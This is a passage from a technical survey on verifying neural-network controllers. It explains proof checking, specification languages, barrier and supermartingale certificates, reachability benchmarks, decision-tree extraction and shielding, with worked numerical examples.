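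Even a correct checker can accept a valid proof about the wrong network. *TorchLean* (2026) gives the example of a certificate based on the wrong padding, the rule for filling in values beyond the edge of an image. The error in auto_LiRPA was similar. If a translator had made that error while writing the network's equations, a Farkas checker given only those equations would have accepted the proof.

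TorchLean addresses this problem by defining the network inside Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. Developers write the network in a style similar to PyTorch, and TorchLean can run it directly or convert it into a graph of basic operations with a fixed meaning. The same graph is the reference for running the network, calculating derivatives, propagating bounds and checking certificates. TorchLean propagates bounds using intervals and CROWN-style linear relaxations. Derivatives matter for networks trained to solve differential equations, because a useful guarantee may have to cover rates of change as well as outputs.

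Verifying networks entirely inside a theorem prover has not scaled well so far. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues report in *Vehicle* that the largest network verified this way has a few hundred neurons. Specialised network verifiers can handle far larger networks, so the common approach is to have a fast, untrusted tool search for a proof and a small, trusted one check it.

### Languages for specifications

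A proof checker does not help if the question it receives is not the one the engineer meant to ask. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that this mismatch is largely a programming-language problem, which researchers have neglected in favour of faster algorithms. Most verifiers read the network from an ONNX file and the specification from a VNN-LIB file, and Cordeiro and colleagues say both formats have serious weaknesses.

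The VNN-LIB format has no reusable definitions and no variables for whole images, so a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines for an image classifier with 792 inputs and 10 classes. Few people could spot a mistake in a file that long. VNN-LIB can also express only searches for counterexamples, so users have to negate the requirement by hand. For example, to prove y < 3, they have to search for an input with y ≥ 3. The format covers one network at a time, so users can't directly state that a compressed network behaves like the original.

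Neither format had a formal definition of what its files mean when Cordeiro and colleagues wrote. The ONNX documentation described convolution in one sentence, as an operator that takes an input and a filter and computes the output. For details of other operations, it referred readers to software such as NumPy and PyTorch. Without a formal definition, nobody can prove that a tool reads or writes these files correctly. A working group has begun writing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

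Training carries a similar risk. Developers often train a network to satisfy a property by adding a penalty for violations, then use a verifier to try to prove that the property holds. If they write the penalty and the verifier's specification separately, the two can differ, and Cordeiro and colleagues cite such discrepancies even for robustness. They would prefer a single language from which a compiler produces both.

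CAISAR, a prototype from France, can pass one specification to many verifiers and handle several networks at once. Vehicle, another prototype, connects to fewer tools, but its type system tracks the dimensions of every array and can reject a specification with mismatched sizes before verification starts. Vehicle can also export a network property to Agda, an interactive theorem prover, for use in a proof about a larger system.

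### The car controller in Vehicle

Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate Vehicle on the car in a cross-wind from the start of this subject, with one complication that the earlier calculation left out. The sensor readings are in metres between −4 and 4, but the network expects inputs between 0 and 1. A conversion x = (s + 4)/8 comes before the network, and the safety argument has to account for it. The full proof has three parts:

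1. The car stays on the road with any controller that satisfies the requirement in metres.
2. Any network that satisfies the converted requirement, combined with the conversion, satisfies the requirement in metres.
3. The trained network satisfies the converted requirement.

Agda proves the first part by induction over time steps, and Marabou proves the third. The second part is difficult for both types of tool because network verifiers can't reason about arbitrary conversion code, and anyone using a theorem prover would have to write a requirement in units with no physical meaning. Vehicle's compiler handles this step automatically.

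The car is simple enough to repeat the compiler's work by hand. The precondition that a reading lies between −3.25 and 3.25 becomes

0.09375 ≤ x ≤ 0.90625

because (−3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.09375 and (3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.90625. For the postcondition, let x₀ be the converted current reading and x₁ the previous one. Substituting s = 8x − 4 turns

−1.25 < c + 2·s_now − s_prev < 1.25

into

2.75 < c + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25

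A counterexample can violate either bound, so Vehicle creates two queries. Marabou searches for an input that makes the middle expression at most 2.75 in the first query, and at least 5.25 in the second. If neither query has a solution, the network meets the requirement. Users normally see only the specification in metres, which an expert on cars can read without knowing about neural networks. Vehicle also uses this specification to generate a loss function for training in TensorFlow and a statement for Agda.

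### What remains to be trusted

Even if Marabou produces proofs for both queries and the verified checker accepts them, the safety of a real car would still depend on several things that neither proof covers.

The specification is one part that proof checking cannot fully verify. Linking the network's property to a system proof catches some errors. If an engineer typed 2.25 instead of 3.25 as the limit on the readings, Marabou might still prove the network property, but the Agda proof would fail because it needs the property for every reading up to 3.25. However, neither proof can establish whether real gusts stay within the assumed limit of 1 unit per step. The problem is harder for image classifiers because nobody can define the set of realistic images. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the usual substitute, small regions around the training images, which leaves out most of the images a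 system will encounter.

The result also depends on correct translation. The network passes from the training software to an ONNX file and then to the verifier's equations, while the specification passes through Vehicle's compiler. If that compiler omitted one of the two queries, the checker would accept a correct proof of half the requirement. Formally defined languages make it possible to prove such translators correct, but until someone does, users have to trust them. They also have to trust Imandra and Agda themselves.

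The checked proof is about exact arithmetic, so the deployed program still needs a separate bound on its rounding errors, and the compiler has to preserve the operations that this bound assumes. The processor also has to execute the code correctly, and the memory has to preserve the weights. A single flipped bit can change a weight after verification, and the proof would then no longer apply to the network running in the car.

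## Certificates for a policy acting in its environment

A network verifier can prove that a controller gives an acceptable output for every permitted input, but proving that a whole run is safe requires an argument about sequences of states. The argument was short for the car in the cross-wind because a simple range of sensor readings was an invariant. For most learned policies nobody knows a suitable invariant in advance. One solution is to train a second neural network as a certificate and then prove that it meets the required conditions.

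### Correct decisions and failed runs

Let x be a vehicle's position relative to the middle of its lane, positive to the right. A natural specification for a single decision is that the controller steers left when the vehicle is right of the middle, and right when it is left of the middle. A controller that changes the position by −2.1x at every step satisfies this specification, but each correction overshoots, because the new position is x − 2.1x = −1.1x. A vehicle that starts 1 unit to the right is 1.1 units to the left after one step and more than 3 units from the middle after 12. A controller that changes the position by −0.5x satisfies the same specification and brings the vehicle back to the middle. The difference only appears over several steps. The collisions that Bak and Tran found in the ACAS Xu prototype likewise resulted from sequences of advisories.

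Small risks also accumulate. If a policy makes a fatal error with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of the other steps, the probability of at least one such error in 1,000 steps is 63 per cent.

### Barrier and ranking functions

Control engineers prove statements about whole runs with certificate functions, which assign a number to every state. Let x′ be the state that follows x when the policy acts. A barrier function B proves that a run never becomes unsafe, and it has to meet three conditions:

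1. B(x) ≤ 1 for every starting state.
2. B(x) > 1 for every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 1, then B(x′) ≤ 1.

The states with B(x) ≤ 1 then form an invariant that contains no unsafe state. Suppose the vehicle corrects half of its error at each step while the wind pushes it by up to 1 unit, so x′ = 0.5x + w with |w| ≤ 1. The function B(x) = |x|/2 is a barrier. If |x| is at most 2, then |x′| is at most 1 + 1 = 2. A vehicle that starts within 2 units of the middle therefore never reaches the edge of the lane at 3 units.

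A ranking function V proves that a run reaches a goal. It is never negative, and there is a fixed ε > 0 such that, in every state outside the goal,

V(x′) ≤ V(x) − ε

Because V cannot fall below zero, the run reaches the goal within V(x₀)/ε steps, where x₀ is the starting state. In still air the vehicle follows x′ = 0.5x. If the goal is to come within 0.1 units of the middle, V(x) = |x| falls by at least 0.05 per step until the vehicle reaches it. A vehicle that starts at 2 arrives within 2/0.05 = 40 steps. It actually needs five, but any finite limit proves that it arrives. Without a fixed ε, V could fall by smaller and smaller amounts and the run might never reach the goal.

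A Lyapunov function uses the same idea to prove that a system settles at an equilibrium. It is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and it decreases along every run.

### Supermartingales

Suppose a random walk moves one step down with probability 0.8 and one step up with probability 0.2. It starts at 3, succeeds if it reaches 0, and fails if it reaches 10. No barrier function can prove it safe, because the first seven steps can all go up, which leads to failure and has probability 0.2⁷, or about 0.000013. A certificate can still prove an upper bound on the probability of failure.

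A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given what has happened so far, is never higher than its present value. A gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game is an example. For the walk, the function V(x) = 3ˣ gives one:

E[V(x′)] = 0.8 · 3ˣ⁻¹ + 0.2 · 3ˣ⁺¹ ≈ 0.867 · V(x)

At the start, V is 3³ = 27. At the point of failure it is 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Let q be the probability of failure, and let the walk stop once it succeeds or fails. The failed runs contribute q · 59,049 to the expected final value of V, and the other runs cannot contribute less than zero. Since the expected value never rises above 27,

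q ≤ 27 / 59,049 = 3⁻⁷ ≈ 0.00046

The same reasoning works for any non-negative supermartingale. The probability that it ever reaches a level λ is at most its starting value divided by λ.

How good the bound is depends on the function. For the same walk, other bases give the following results:

| V(x) | Expected next value | Bound on the probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2ˣ | 0.8 · V(x) | 0.0078 |
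| 3ˣ | 0.867 · V(x) | 0.00046 |
| 4ˣ | V(x) | 0.000061 |
| 5ˣ | 1.16 · V(x) | None |

The exact probability is about 0.000060, so the bound from 4ˣ is almost exact. But 4ˣ does not show that the walk ever reaches 0 or 10, because its expected value would also stay constant if the walk stood still forever. Proving that the walk ends requires a ranking function, whose expected value falls by a fixed amount at each step. V(x) = x falls by 0.6 per step on average, so the walk ends after an expected 3/0.6 = 5 steps at most. It therefore stops at 0 or 10 with probability 1, and together with the bound from 3ˣ, this shows that it succeeds with probability at least 0.9995.

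### Reach-avoid certificates

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, combined both arguments in a single function. They study systems of the form

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ), ωₜ)

where π is the policy and ωₜ is a random disturbance drawn from a known distribution. The set of states is bounded, and f has a known Lipschitz constant. For a required probability of success p below 1, a reach-avoid supermartingale is a continuous function V that meets four conditions:

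1. V(x) ≥ 0 for every state.
2. V(x) ≤ 1 for every starting state.
3. V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) for every unsafe state.
4. For some fixed ε > 0, E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) − ε in every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

If such a function exists, then from every starting state the policy has probability at least p of reaching the goal without first entering an unsafe state. This guarantee has no time limit. Many earlier methods for random systems approximated the system by a finite Markov decision process. The approximation error grew with each step, so these methods could only cover a fixed number of steps.

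The random walk fits this definition with V(x) = 3ˣ⁻³. V is 1 at the start and 2,187 at the point of failure, so p is 1 − 1/2,187. The expected decrease in V is smallest at x = 1, where it is about 0.015.

The proof tracks the value of V along a run, setting it to 0 once the run reaches the goal and holding it at 1/(1 − p) once V reaches that level. The resulting process is a non-negative supermartingale, so by a standard theorem it converges with probability 1. It can't converge to a value between 0 and 1/(1 − p), because its expected value falls by at least ε at each step until it reaches one of them. Since V starts at 1 or less, the probability of reaching 1/(1 − p) is at most 1 − p. V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state, so the run reaches the goal before any unsafe state with probability at least p.

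Two older certificates are special cases. If there are no unsafe states and V decreases everywhere outside the goal, V is a ranking supermartingale and proves that the system reaches the goal with probability 1. If there is no goal and ε is zero, V is a stochastic barrier function, which gives an upper bound on the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe. The definition cannot prove that the system avoids an unsafe set with probability 1, because 1/(1 − p) is undefined at p = 1.

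### The learner-verifier loop

For the random walk, a person can guess a suitable V. For harder systems, Žikelić and colleagues represent V as a neural network and train it together with the policy:

1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a starting policy, with a reward of 1 in the goal and −1 in unsafe states.
2. The learner trains the policy and a candidate V to meet the conditions at a finite collection of states. For example, the penalty for a starting state is V(x) − 1 if this is positive, and zero otherwise.
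3. The verifier checks whether the candidate meets the conditions in the whole set of states.
4. If the check succeeds, the loop returns the policy with its guarantee. If not, the verifier adds the states where the check failed to the learner's collection, makes its own grid finer, and the loop goes back to step 2.

If time runs out first, the method returns "unknown". The learner estimates expected values from random samples, but this does not weaken the guarantee, because the verifier computes its own bounds. The method is an example of what Jha and Seshia call formal inductive synthesis.

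The last operation in the certificate network cannot produce a negative number, so every candidate meets the first condition. To check the conditions on starting and unsafe states, the verifier divides the state space into cells and bounds V on each cell by passing intervals through the network.

The expected decrease is harder to verify because no general formula is known for the expected output of a neural network under a random disturbance. The verifier therefore divides the possible disturbances into small ranges. It computes an upper bound on V(x′) for each range, multiplies it by the probability of that range, and adds the results.

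There are also infinitely many states to check. The verifier tests only the points of a grid but requires a larger decrease there:

E[V(x′)] < V(x) − τK, where K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1)

Here τ is the mesh, chosen so that every state is within distance τ of a grid point, and L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. The formula for K accounts for the differences between a grid point and a state within τ of it. The policy's actions at the two can differ by up to L_π · τ, so the state and action together can differ by up to (L_π + 1) · τ. The next states can then differ by up to L_f · (L_π + 1) · τ, and the values of V there by up to L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1) · τ. The values of V at the present states can differ by up to L_V · τ. These two bounds on V add up to τK, so a decrease larger than τK at the grid point guarantees some decrease at every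 nearby state.

For example, if L_V = 2 and the other two constants are 1, then K = 6. With a mesh of 0.01, the expected value has to fall by more than 0.06 at each grid point. To keep this margin small, the learner also penalises policies and certificates with large Lipschitz constants.

A grid point can fail the test only because the mesh is too coarse. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) describes a version of the loop in which the verifier can refine the grid around just that point. If the verifier finds what the paper calls a hard violation, it stops refining and returns all the violations to the learner. This version also trains the logarithm of the certificate. Proving a probability of 0.9999 requires V to rise from at most 1 in the starting states to at least 10,000 in the unsafe states. Its logarithm only has to rise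 from 0 to about 9.2, so the network can be flatter.

### Certified probabilities and the cost of the grid

Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on three tasks, with three hours of computing time for each run. The first is a two-dimensional linear system with limited control force and random noise. The second is an inverted pendulum with added noise. The third requires an agent to reach a target without hitting either of two obstacles. The policy and the certificate were networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons each.

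For comparison, the researchers adapted an older method that proves that the policy reaches the goal but ignores the unsafe states. They then calculated a probability from how high the resulting certificate was in the unsafe states. The table gives the highest probability of success that each method proved.

| Task | Reach-avoid certificate | Adapted older method |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 93.3% | 83.4% |
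| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | No proof |

These figures are proved lower bounds on the probability of success in the modelled systems, so the policies may succeed more often. The bounds are still too weak for many safety-critical uses, because a guarantee of 90.4 per cent allows failure in almost one run in ten.

In a second experiment, the researchers started with policies that had 20 rounds of initial training instead of 100. When they kept these policies fixed and trained only the certificate, the loop failed on all three tasks. The policies may still have been safe, because a search that runs out of time doesn't settle whether a policy is safe. When the loop could also change the policy, it certified probabilities of 96.7 per cent for the two-dimensional system and 80.9 per cent for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. The figure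 for the two-dimensional system is higher than in the first experiment despite the shorter initial training, so the certified probability probably depends on how well the search went as well as on how safe the policy is.

The grid limits how far the method scales. With 100 cells per dimension, the grid has 10⁴ cells for a system with two state variables and 10¹⁶ for a system with eight. At a million cells per second, checking the larger grid once would take more than 300 years. Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by 4 in two dimensions and by 256 in eight.

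The growth is even faster if τ stays the same, because Žikelić and colleagues measure distance by adding up the differences in all coordinates. To keep every state within τ of a grid point, the cells must be a quarter as wide in eight dimensions as in two. Local refinement saves work where a coarse grid is enough, but the verifier must still cover the whole region.

### Value functions as certificates

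Many reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate the value function V^π(s), which is the expected sum of future rewards when policy π acts from state s, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ for some γ between 0 and 1. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that with suitable rewards, the value function of a policy that meets its specification contains a certificate. Developers might then obtain certificates from standard learning algorithms instead of training them separately.

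The result covers specifications in linear temporal logic, which describes runs with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". An example is "visit the charging station again and again, and never fall into a hole". A small automaton runs alongside the environment and records progress towards the specification. The specification becomes one or more Streett pairs (A, B), where A and B are sets of combined states of the environment and the automaton. A run satisfies a pair if it visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often. For the charging station, A contains all states and B contains those at the station. For the hole, A contains the states in which the automaton has a permanent record of a fall, and B is empty.

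A certificate for one pair (A, B) is a non-negative function W on an invariant that contains the starting states. The expected value of W must fall by at least a fixed ε in states of A outside B, must not rise in states outside both sets, and may rise in B. Because W is non-negative, its expected value cannot keep falling forever, so a run has probability 0 of continuing to visit A without ever returning to B.

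Abate and colleagues' first design gives a reward of 1 for each step in B, and also for each step in a state from which the policy will never visit A or B again. All other steps earn nothing. The largest possible sum of rewards is 1/(1 − γ), and the certificate is the shortfall from that maximum:

W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V^π(s)

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the policy moves straight to a rewarded region and stays there. Each step towards the region removes one factor of γ from the value, which is 8.1 two steps away, 9 one step away and 10 inside. W therefore falls from 1.9 to 1 and then to 0.

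The theorem makes three assumptions about the policy:

- There is a known invariant that contains the starting states.
- From every state in the invariant, the policy reaches a rewarded state with probability 1.
- A single finite number H limits the expected time this takes from all states in A outside B.

The expected decrease in those states is then at least (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹.

This design requires knowing from which states the policy will never visit A or B again, which Abate and colleagues consider unrealistic in general. The problem does not arise for requirements like the charging station, where A contains every state and the reward depends only on B. For other cases, they offer a second design with a reward in B, a penalty in A outside B, and discounting only in those states. It assumes a limit on the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B. The reward must also be large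 enough relative to the penalty, about 8.4 times as large for a limit of 7 and γ = 0.99. How well learning algorithms work with this unusual form of discounting is an open question.

Both theorems assume that the policy satisfies the specification with probability 1, which is what a developer wants to find out. In practice, a developer would use the value function to get a candidate W, then separately check that W meets the conditions. If it does, the guarantee holds regardless of where W came from, even if nobody has confirmed the theorems' assumptions. The method can't certify smaller probabilities, so no such certificate exists for the random walk, which avoids failure with a probability of about 0.99994.

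Abate and colleagues tested the theory on a 20-by-20 maze. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and slips to each side with probability 1/6. They wrote eight specifications and chose two policies for each, one that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that does not. They obtained valid certificates for all eight satisfying policies, and the certificate conditions failed for the other eight. PRISM, an established verifier for probabilistic systems, independently confirmed which policies satisfied their specifications.

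The automata have at most seven states, so the combined systems have at most 2,800 states. At this size, a computer can solve the equations for the value function directly, list the reachable states to obtain an invariant, and check the conditions in each state. PRISM can also answer the question without a certificate. The experiment therefore supports the theory but does not yet verify anything existing tools could not.

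The theorems also hold for continuous states, but these can't be listed one by one, so a neural network would have to approximate the value function from sampled runs. Small errors in the approximation could invalidate the certificate. With γ = 0.99 and H = 200, for example, the theorem guarantees a decrease of only about 0.0014 per step in a function that can be as large as 100. Verification would also require finding an invariant and checking the conditions at infinitely many states, which again means using grids or similar methods. If the check failed, the cause could be the policy or the approximation. Abate and colleagues leave these experiments to future work.

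### Reachability analysis over a fixed horizon

Reachability analysis can prove safety without a certificate function. It takes the set of possible initial states and computes a set that contains every state the system can reach after one step, then two, and so on up to a fixed time. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, every run is safe up to that time. Sound tools for continuous motion also enclose the states between steps.

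The difficulty is keeping the sets small. Suppose the vehicle corrects half of its error at each step, x′ = x − 0.5x, and starts with x between −1 and 1. The correction is then between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that adds the two ranges without accounting for how the correction depends on x gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps its range is about ±58, although the vehicle is within 0.001 of the middle. Good tools therefore track how the network's output depends on the state and divide the starting set into smaller pieces when necessary.

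ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, includes a category for neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks, with time horizons from 0.4 to 40 seconds. Some of the controllers were trained by reinforcement learning, and others were trained to imitate an existing controller. CORA represents sets with polynomials. CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds of alpha-beta-CROWN with a separate method for the system's motion, and JuliaReach and immrax use related techniques.

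The following table lists selected results and the computing times for the proofs. "Open" means the tool could neither prove nor refute the property.

| Benchmark | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 6 s | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 7.6 s |
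| Robot navigation, standard training | 6 s | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Open |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 1 s | Open | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Open |
| Airplane | 2 s | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | Open | No result listed | Open |

The quadrotor has 12 state variables, far too many for a uniform grid to cover. But its starting set is small, and reachability analysis only has to follow the states that can occur. CROWN-Reach still had to divide the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the property only when the uncertainty in each of the six starting values that vary was a hundred times smaller.

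Training can make a controller much easier to verify. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but the developers trained the robust one on sets of nearby states rather than single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the standard one.

Two benchmarks remained largely unsolved. In spacecraft docking, the permitted speed depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other craft. Simulated runs look stable, but the sets CORA computes grow too large to be useful. In CartPole, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart and updates its command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA succeeded only when each starting range was reduced to 40 per cent of its size, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original four-dimensional set.

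The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, so they are much smaller than the largest networks in VNN-COMP. Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025. The main improvement was in speed. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

A proof that covers only the first five seconds of a run can sometimes be extended indefinitely. For example, if all the states reachable after five seconds lie inside the original starting set, the same argument applies to the next five seconds, and so on. A supermartingale certificate covers unlimited time from the outset, but somebody has to find it first, and it normally leaves some probability of failure. Reachability analysis covers every run that the model allows, which is possible only if the disturbances have fixed limits.

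### Dependence on the environment model

All of these guarantees are proved for a model of the environment, so a correct proof can give a wrong bound if the model is inaccurate. If the random walk actually steps up with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2, the expected next value of 3ˣ is 1.13 times the present one, and 3ˣ is no longer a certificate. The true probability of failure is then about 0.0024, five times the proved bound of 0.00046.

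Some certificates tolerate errors in the model. The function 3ˣ remains a supermartingale as long as the probability of stepping up is at most 0.25, so it proves the same bound for all those walks. The function 4ˣ gives a tighter bound when that probability is 0.2 but fails at any higher probability.

Engineers usually have to estimate such probabilities from data. Suppose they observe 1,000 independent steps, of which 200 go up. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval extends to about 0.225, which is within the range that 3ˣ covers. With only 100 steps, 20 of them going up, the interval would extend to about 0.28, which is too high. Even when the interval is within the range, the bound on failure depends on both a proof about the model and a statistical guarantee that the model is accurate enough.

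The result can also depend on how often the controller updates its command. In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a neural network has to bring a pendulum into a given range within half a second and keep it there for another half second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach modeled the network as updating its command every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies, and proved the property. immrax can only model a network that reacts continuously. Under that model the same network violates the property, as a simulated run confirms.

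The results for VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance benchmark for aircraft, similarly depend on the pilot. Its networks issue advisories such as "do not climb", and the pilot can comply with different accelerations. With an initial vertical speed of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the aircraft safe if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. They found violations if the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. None of the tools proved the full specification, which covers every possible sequence of choices.

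Discrete-time certificates have a further gap, because they cover only the states at each step. A vehicle could hit an obstacle between two steps and still satisfy the specification, if it was on one side of the obstacle at the first step and on the other side at the second.

A change in the dynamics, disturbances, goal or unsafe states requires checking the certificate's conditions again. *VeRecycle* (2025) addresses how to reclaim guarantees from probabilistic certificates after a system changes. Abate and colleagues note that shields, which block unsafe actions while the policy is running, also require a model of the environment.

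## Replacing or restraining a neural policy with parts that can be verified

The methods in the previous section analyse the policy network itself, so they become harder to use as the network grows. An engineer can instead verify a smaller component that either determines every action or limits which actions can occur. One option is to fit a simple program to the network's behaviour and run that program in its place. The other is to keep the network but let a verified guard overrule it. In both cases, the size of the network has little effect on the difficulty of the proof.

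### Extracting a decision tree

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of tests on single numbers, such as whether the ball is left of a certain point. The tests divide the states into boxes, with one action for each box. This makes some properties easy to check. For example, a program can find how far a state can shift before the action changes by computing the distance to the nearest box with a different action.

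Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used an algorithm called VIPER to extract such trees from trained networks:

1. Run the network, and record the states it visits and the actions it chooses.
2. Train a tree to predict these actions.
3. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree visits.
4. Add these records to the data, train a new tree and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

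The third step is necessary because small mistakes can lead the tree into states that the network never visits.

VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake could lose more reward. The weight is proportional to the difference between the network's estimates of future reward for its own action and for the worst one. Suppose these estimates are 20 and 19.9 while the ball is far away, but 20 and 0 just before it lands. The second state then appears 200 times as often in the training data. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes for a perfect score, while an older method without this weighting needed 7,967.

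Bastani and colleagues could not prove that the Atari tree always wins because they had no model of the game's dynamics, so they built a simpler version in which a single paddle has to keep a ball in play. VIPER extracted a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test games. To prove that this tree never loses, they had to show that a ball falling from the upper half of the screen always bounces back up within 40 steps. They wrote these steps as linear inequalities and passed them to Z3, an SMT solver.

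Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not fail in this case, so the extraction had introduced the fault. Either adding a test at the top of the tree or lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 fixed the fault. Z3 then proved that the repaired system never loses. Each check took about five seconds or less.

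Extraction can also reduce performance. On a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. A tree of that size is also hard to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people cannot work through the calculations of deep VIPER trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that VIPER does not find the best trade-off between size and performance.

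The Pong trees also take positions and velocities as input instead of images. A robot with a camera would need another component to extract these numbers, and the proof would not cover that component.

### Shielding on a small grid

A shield leaves the policy in place and blocks actions that could make safety impossible to maintain. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted this idea from conventional systems to reinforcement learning. A small grid is enough to show the calculation:

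```
     1   2   3   4
A    .   .   .   .
B    .   ~   ~   X
C    .   .   .   .
```

A robot can move one cell up, down, left or right per step. If it tries to move into the outer edge, it stays where it is. X marks a hole. On ice (~), the robot may move as commanded or slip one cell to the right instead.

The calculation starts with all 12 cells and removes those from which no choice of actions guarantees safety. It first removes the hole, B4. It then removes B3, because a robot there may slip into the hole whatever action it chooses, and then B2, because the robot may slip from there to B3. Each of the nine remaining cells has an action that certainly leads to another remaining cell, so the calculation stops.

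Researchers call the remaining set the winning region, because the calculation treats the environment as an opponent that always picks the worst outcome. The shield blocks the seven actions that could lead out of this region: "right" in B1, "down" in A2, A3 and A4, and "up" in C2, C3 and C4. The winning region is then an invariant for every policy that runs behind the shield, including one that is still learning.

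The shield can list the permitted actions before the policy chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that both kinds enforce the specification and block an action only if, in the model, taking it would make it impossible to rule out a violation. The second kind works with a policy that was trained without a shield. The shield normally has to stay active after training, since the policy may never have learned to avoid the blocked actions.

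Some specifications require the shield to block actions that could lead to a violation later. In one example, a water tank must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and has to stay open for at least three seconds, and the outflow may be zero. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because opening it at 94 litres could raise the level to 94 + 3 · 2 = 100. In the grid-world experiments, only agents without a shield incurred penalties for unsafe behaviour. Computing each shield took two seconds or less.

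### A synthesised program as the guard

A pendulum's states are continuous, so a computer cannot list them all as it can the cells of a grid. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) combined extraction with shielding to handle continuous states and actions. They fit a simple program to the network, prove the program safe, and use it as a backup when the network's proposed action is risky.

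The user supplies a template for the program. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, it is

a = θ₁η + θ₂ω

where a is the control action. The search starts with both coefficients at zero and repeatedly makes small random changes. It runs the resulting programs in a model of the pendulum and moves towards coefficients that imitate the network more closely, with a large penalty for unsafe states. In one case it found a = −12.05η − 5.87ω. A solver then looks for a polynomial that acts as a barrier function for this program, which gives an invariant.

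Often, one such program can't be proved safe from every starting state. The method picks an uncovered starting state and looks for a program and an invariant for a region around it. If the proof fails, it halves the width of the region and tries again. If the proof succeeds, it stores the program with its invariant and picks another uncovered state. Zhu and colleagues call the uncovered states counterexamples, although they only lack a proof and may not lead to a failure. For the Duffing oscillator, a standard nonlinear system, the first program was 0.39x − 1.41y. Its invariant did not cover the starting state x = 2.249, y = 2. A second program, 0.88x − 2.34y, covered the remaining starting states.

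The result is a list of rules of the form "if the state is in this invariant, use this program". Once the invariants cover all starting states, the list is safe in the model. But the search may never finish, because the regions can shrink indefinitely.

At run time, the guard predicts the state that would follow the network's action. If that state lies within the invariants, the network acts. Otherwise, the program acts and keeps the system within them. The guard checks only the predicted state, so it doesn't need access to the network's weights.

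Zhu and colleagues tested 15 control problems with 2 to 18 state variables, using 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps for each. Without a guard, the networks failed in eight of the problems. The guard prevented all these failures and increased running time by 2 to 21 per cent. The table shows six of the problems. The last two columns give the average number of steps until the system settled.

| Problem | Variables | Failures without guard | Interventions | Extra running time | Steps, guarded network | Steps, program alone |
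|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.03% | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| CartPole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The program alone was slower in every problem, which is the reason for keeping the network. Interventions were rare even for the oscillator, at under 2 per cent of its five million decisions, and about a quarter of these interventions were unnecessary. In the car platoon, the guard often had to intervene several times in a row because the network kept proposing unsafe actions.

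A guard can also be faster to replace than a network. When the pendulum was made 0.3 kilograms heavier, a network trained for the old weight failed in 77 of 1,000 runs. Synthesising a new guard took under ten minutes, while training a network of that size took at least 25. The new guard prevented the failures but intervened 8,748 times.

### Larger continuous spaces and partial observation

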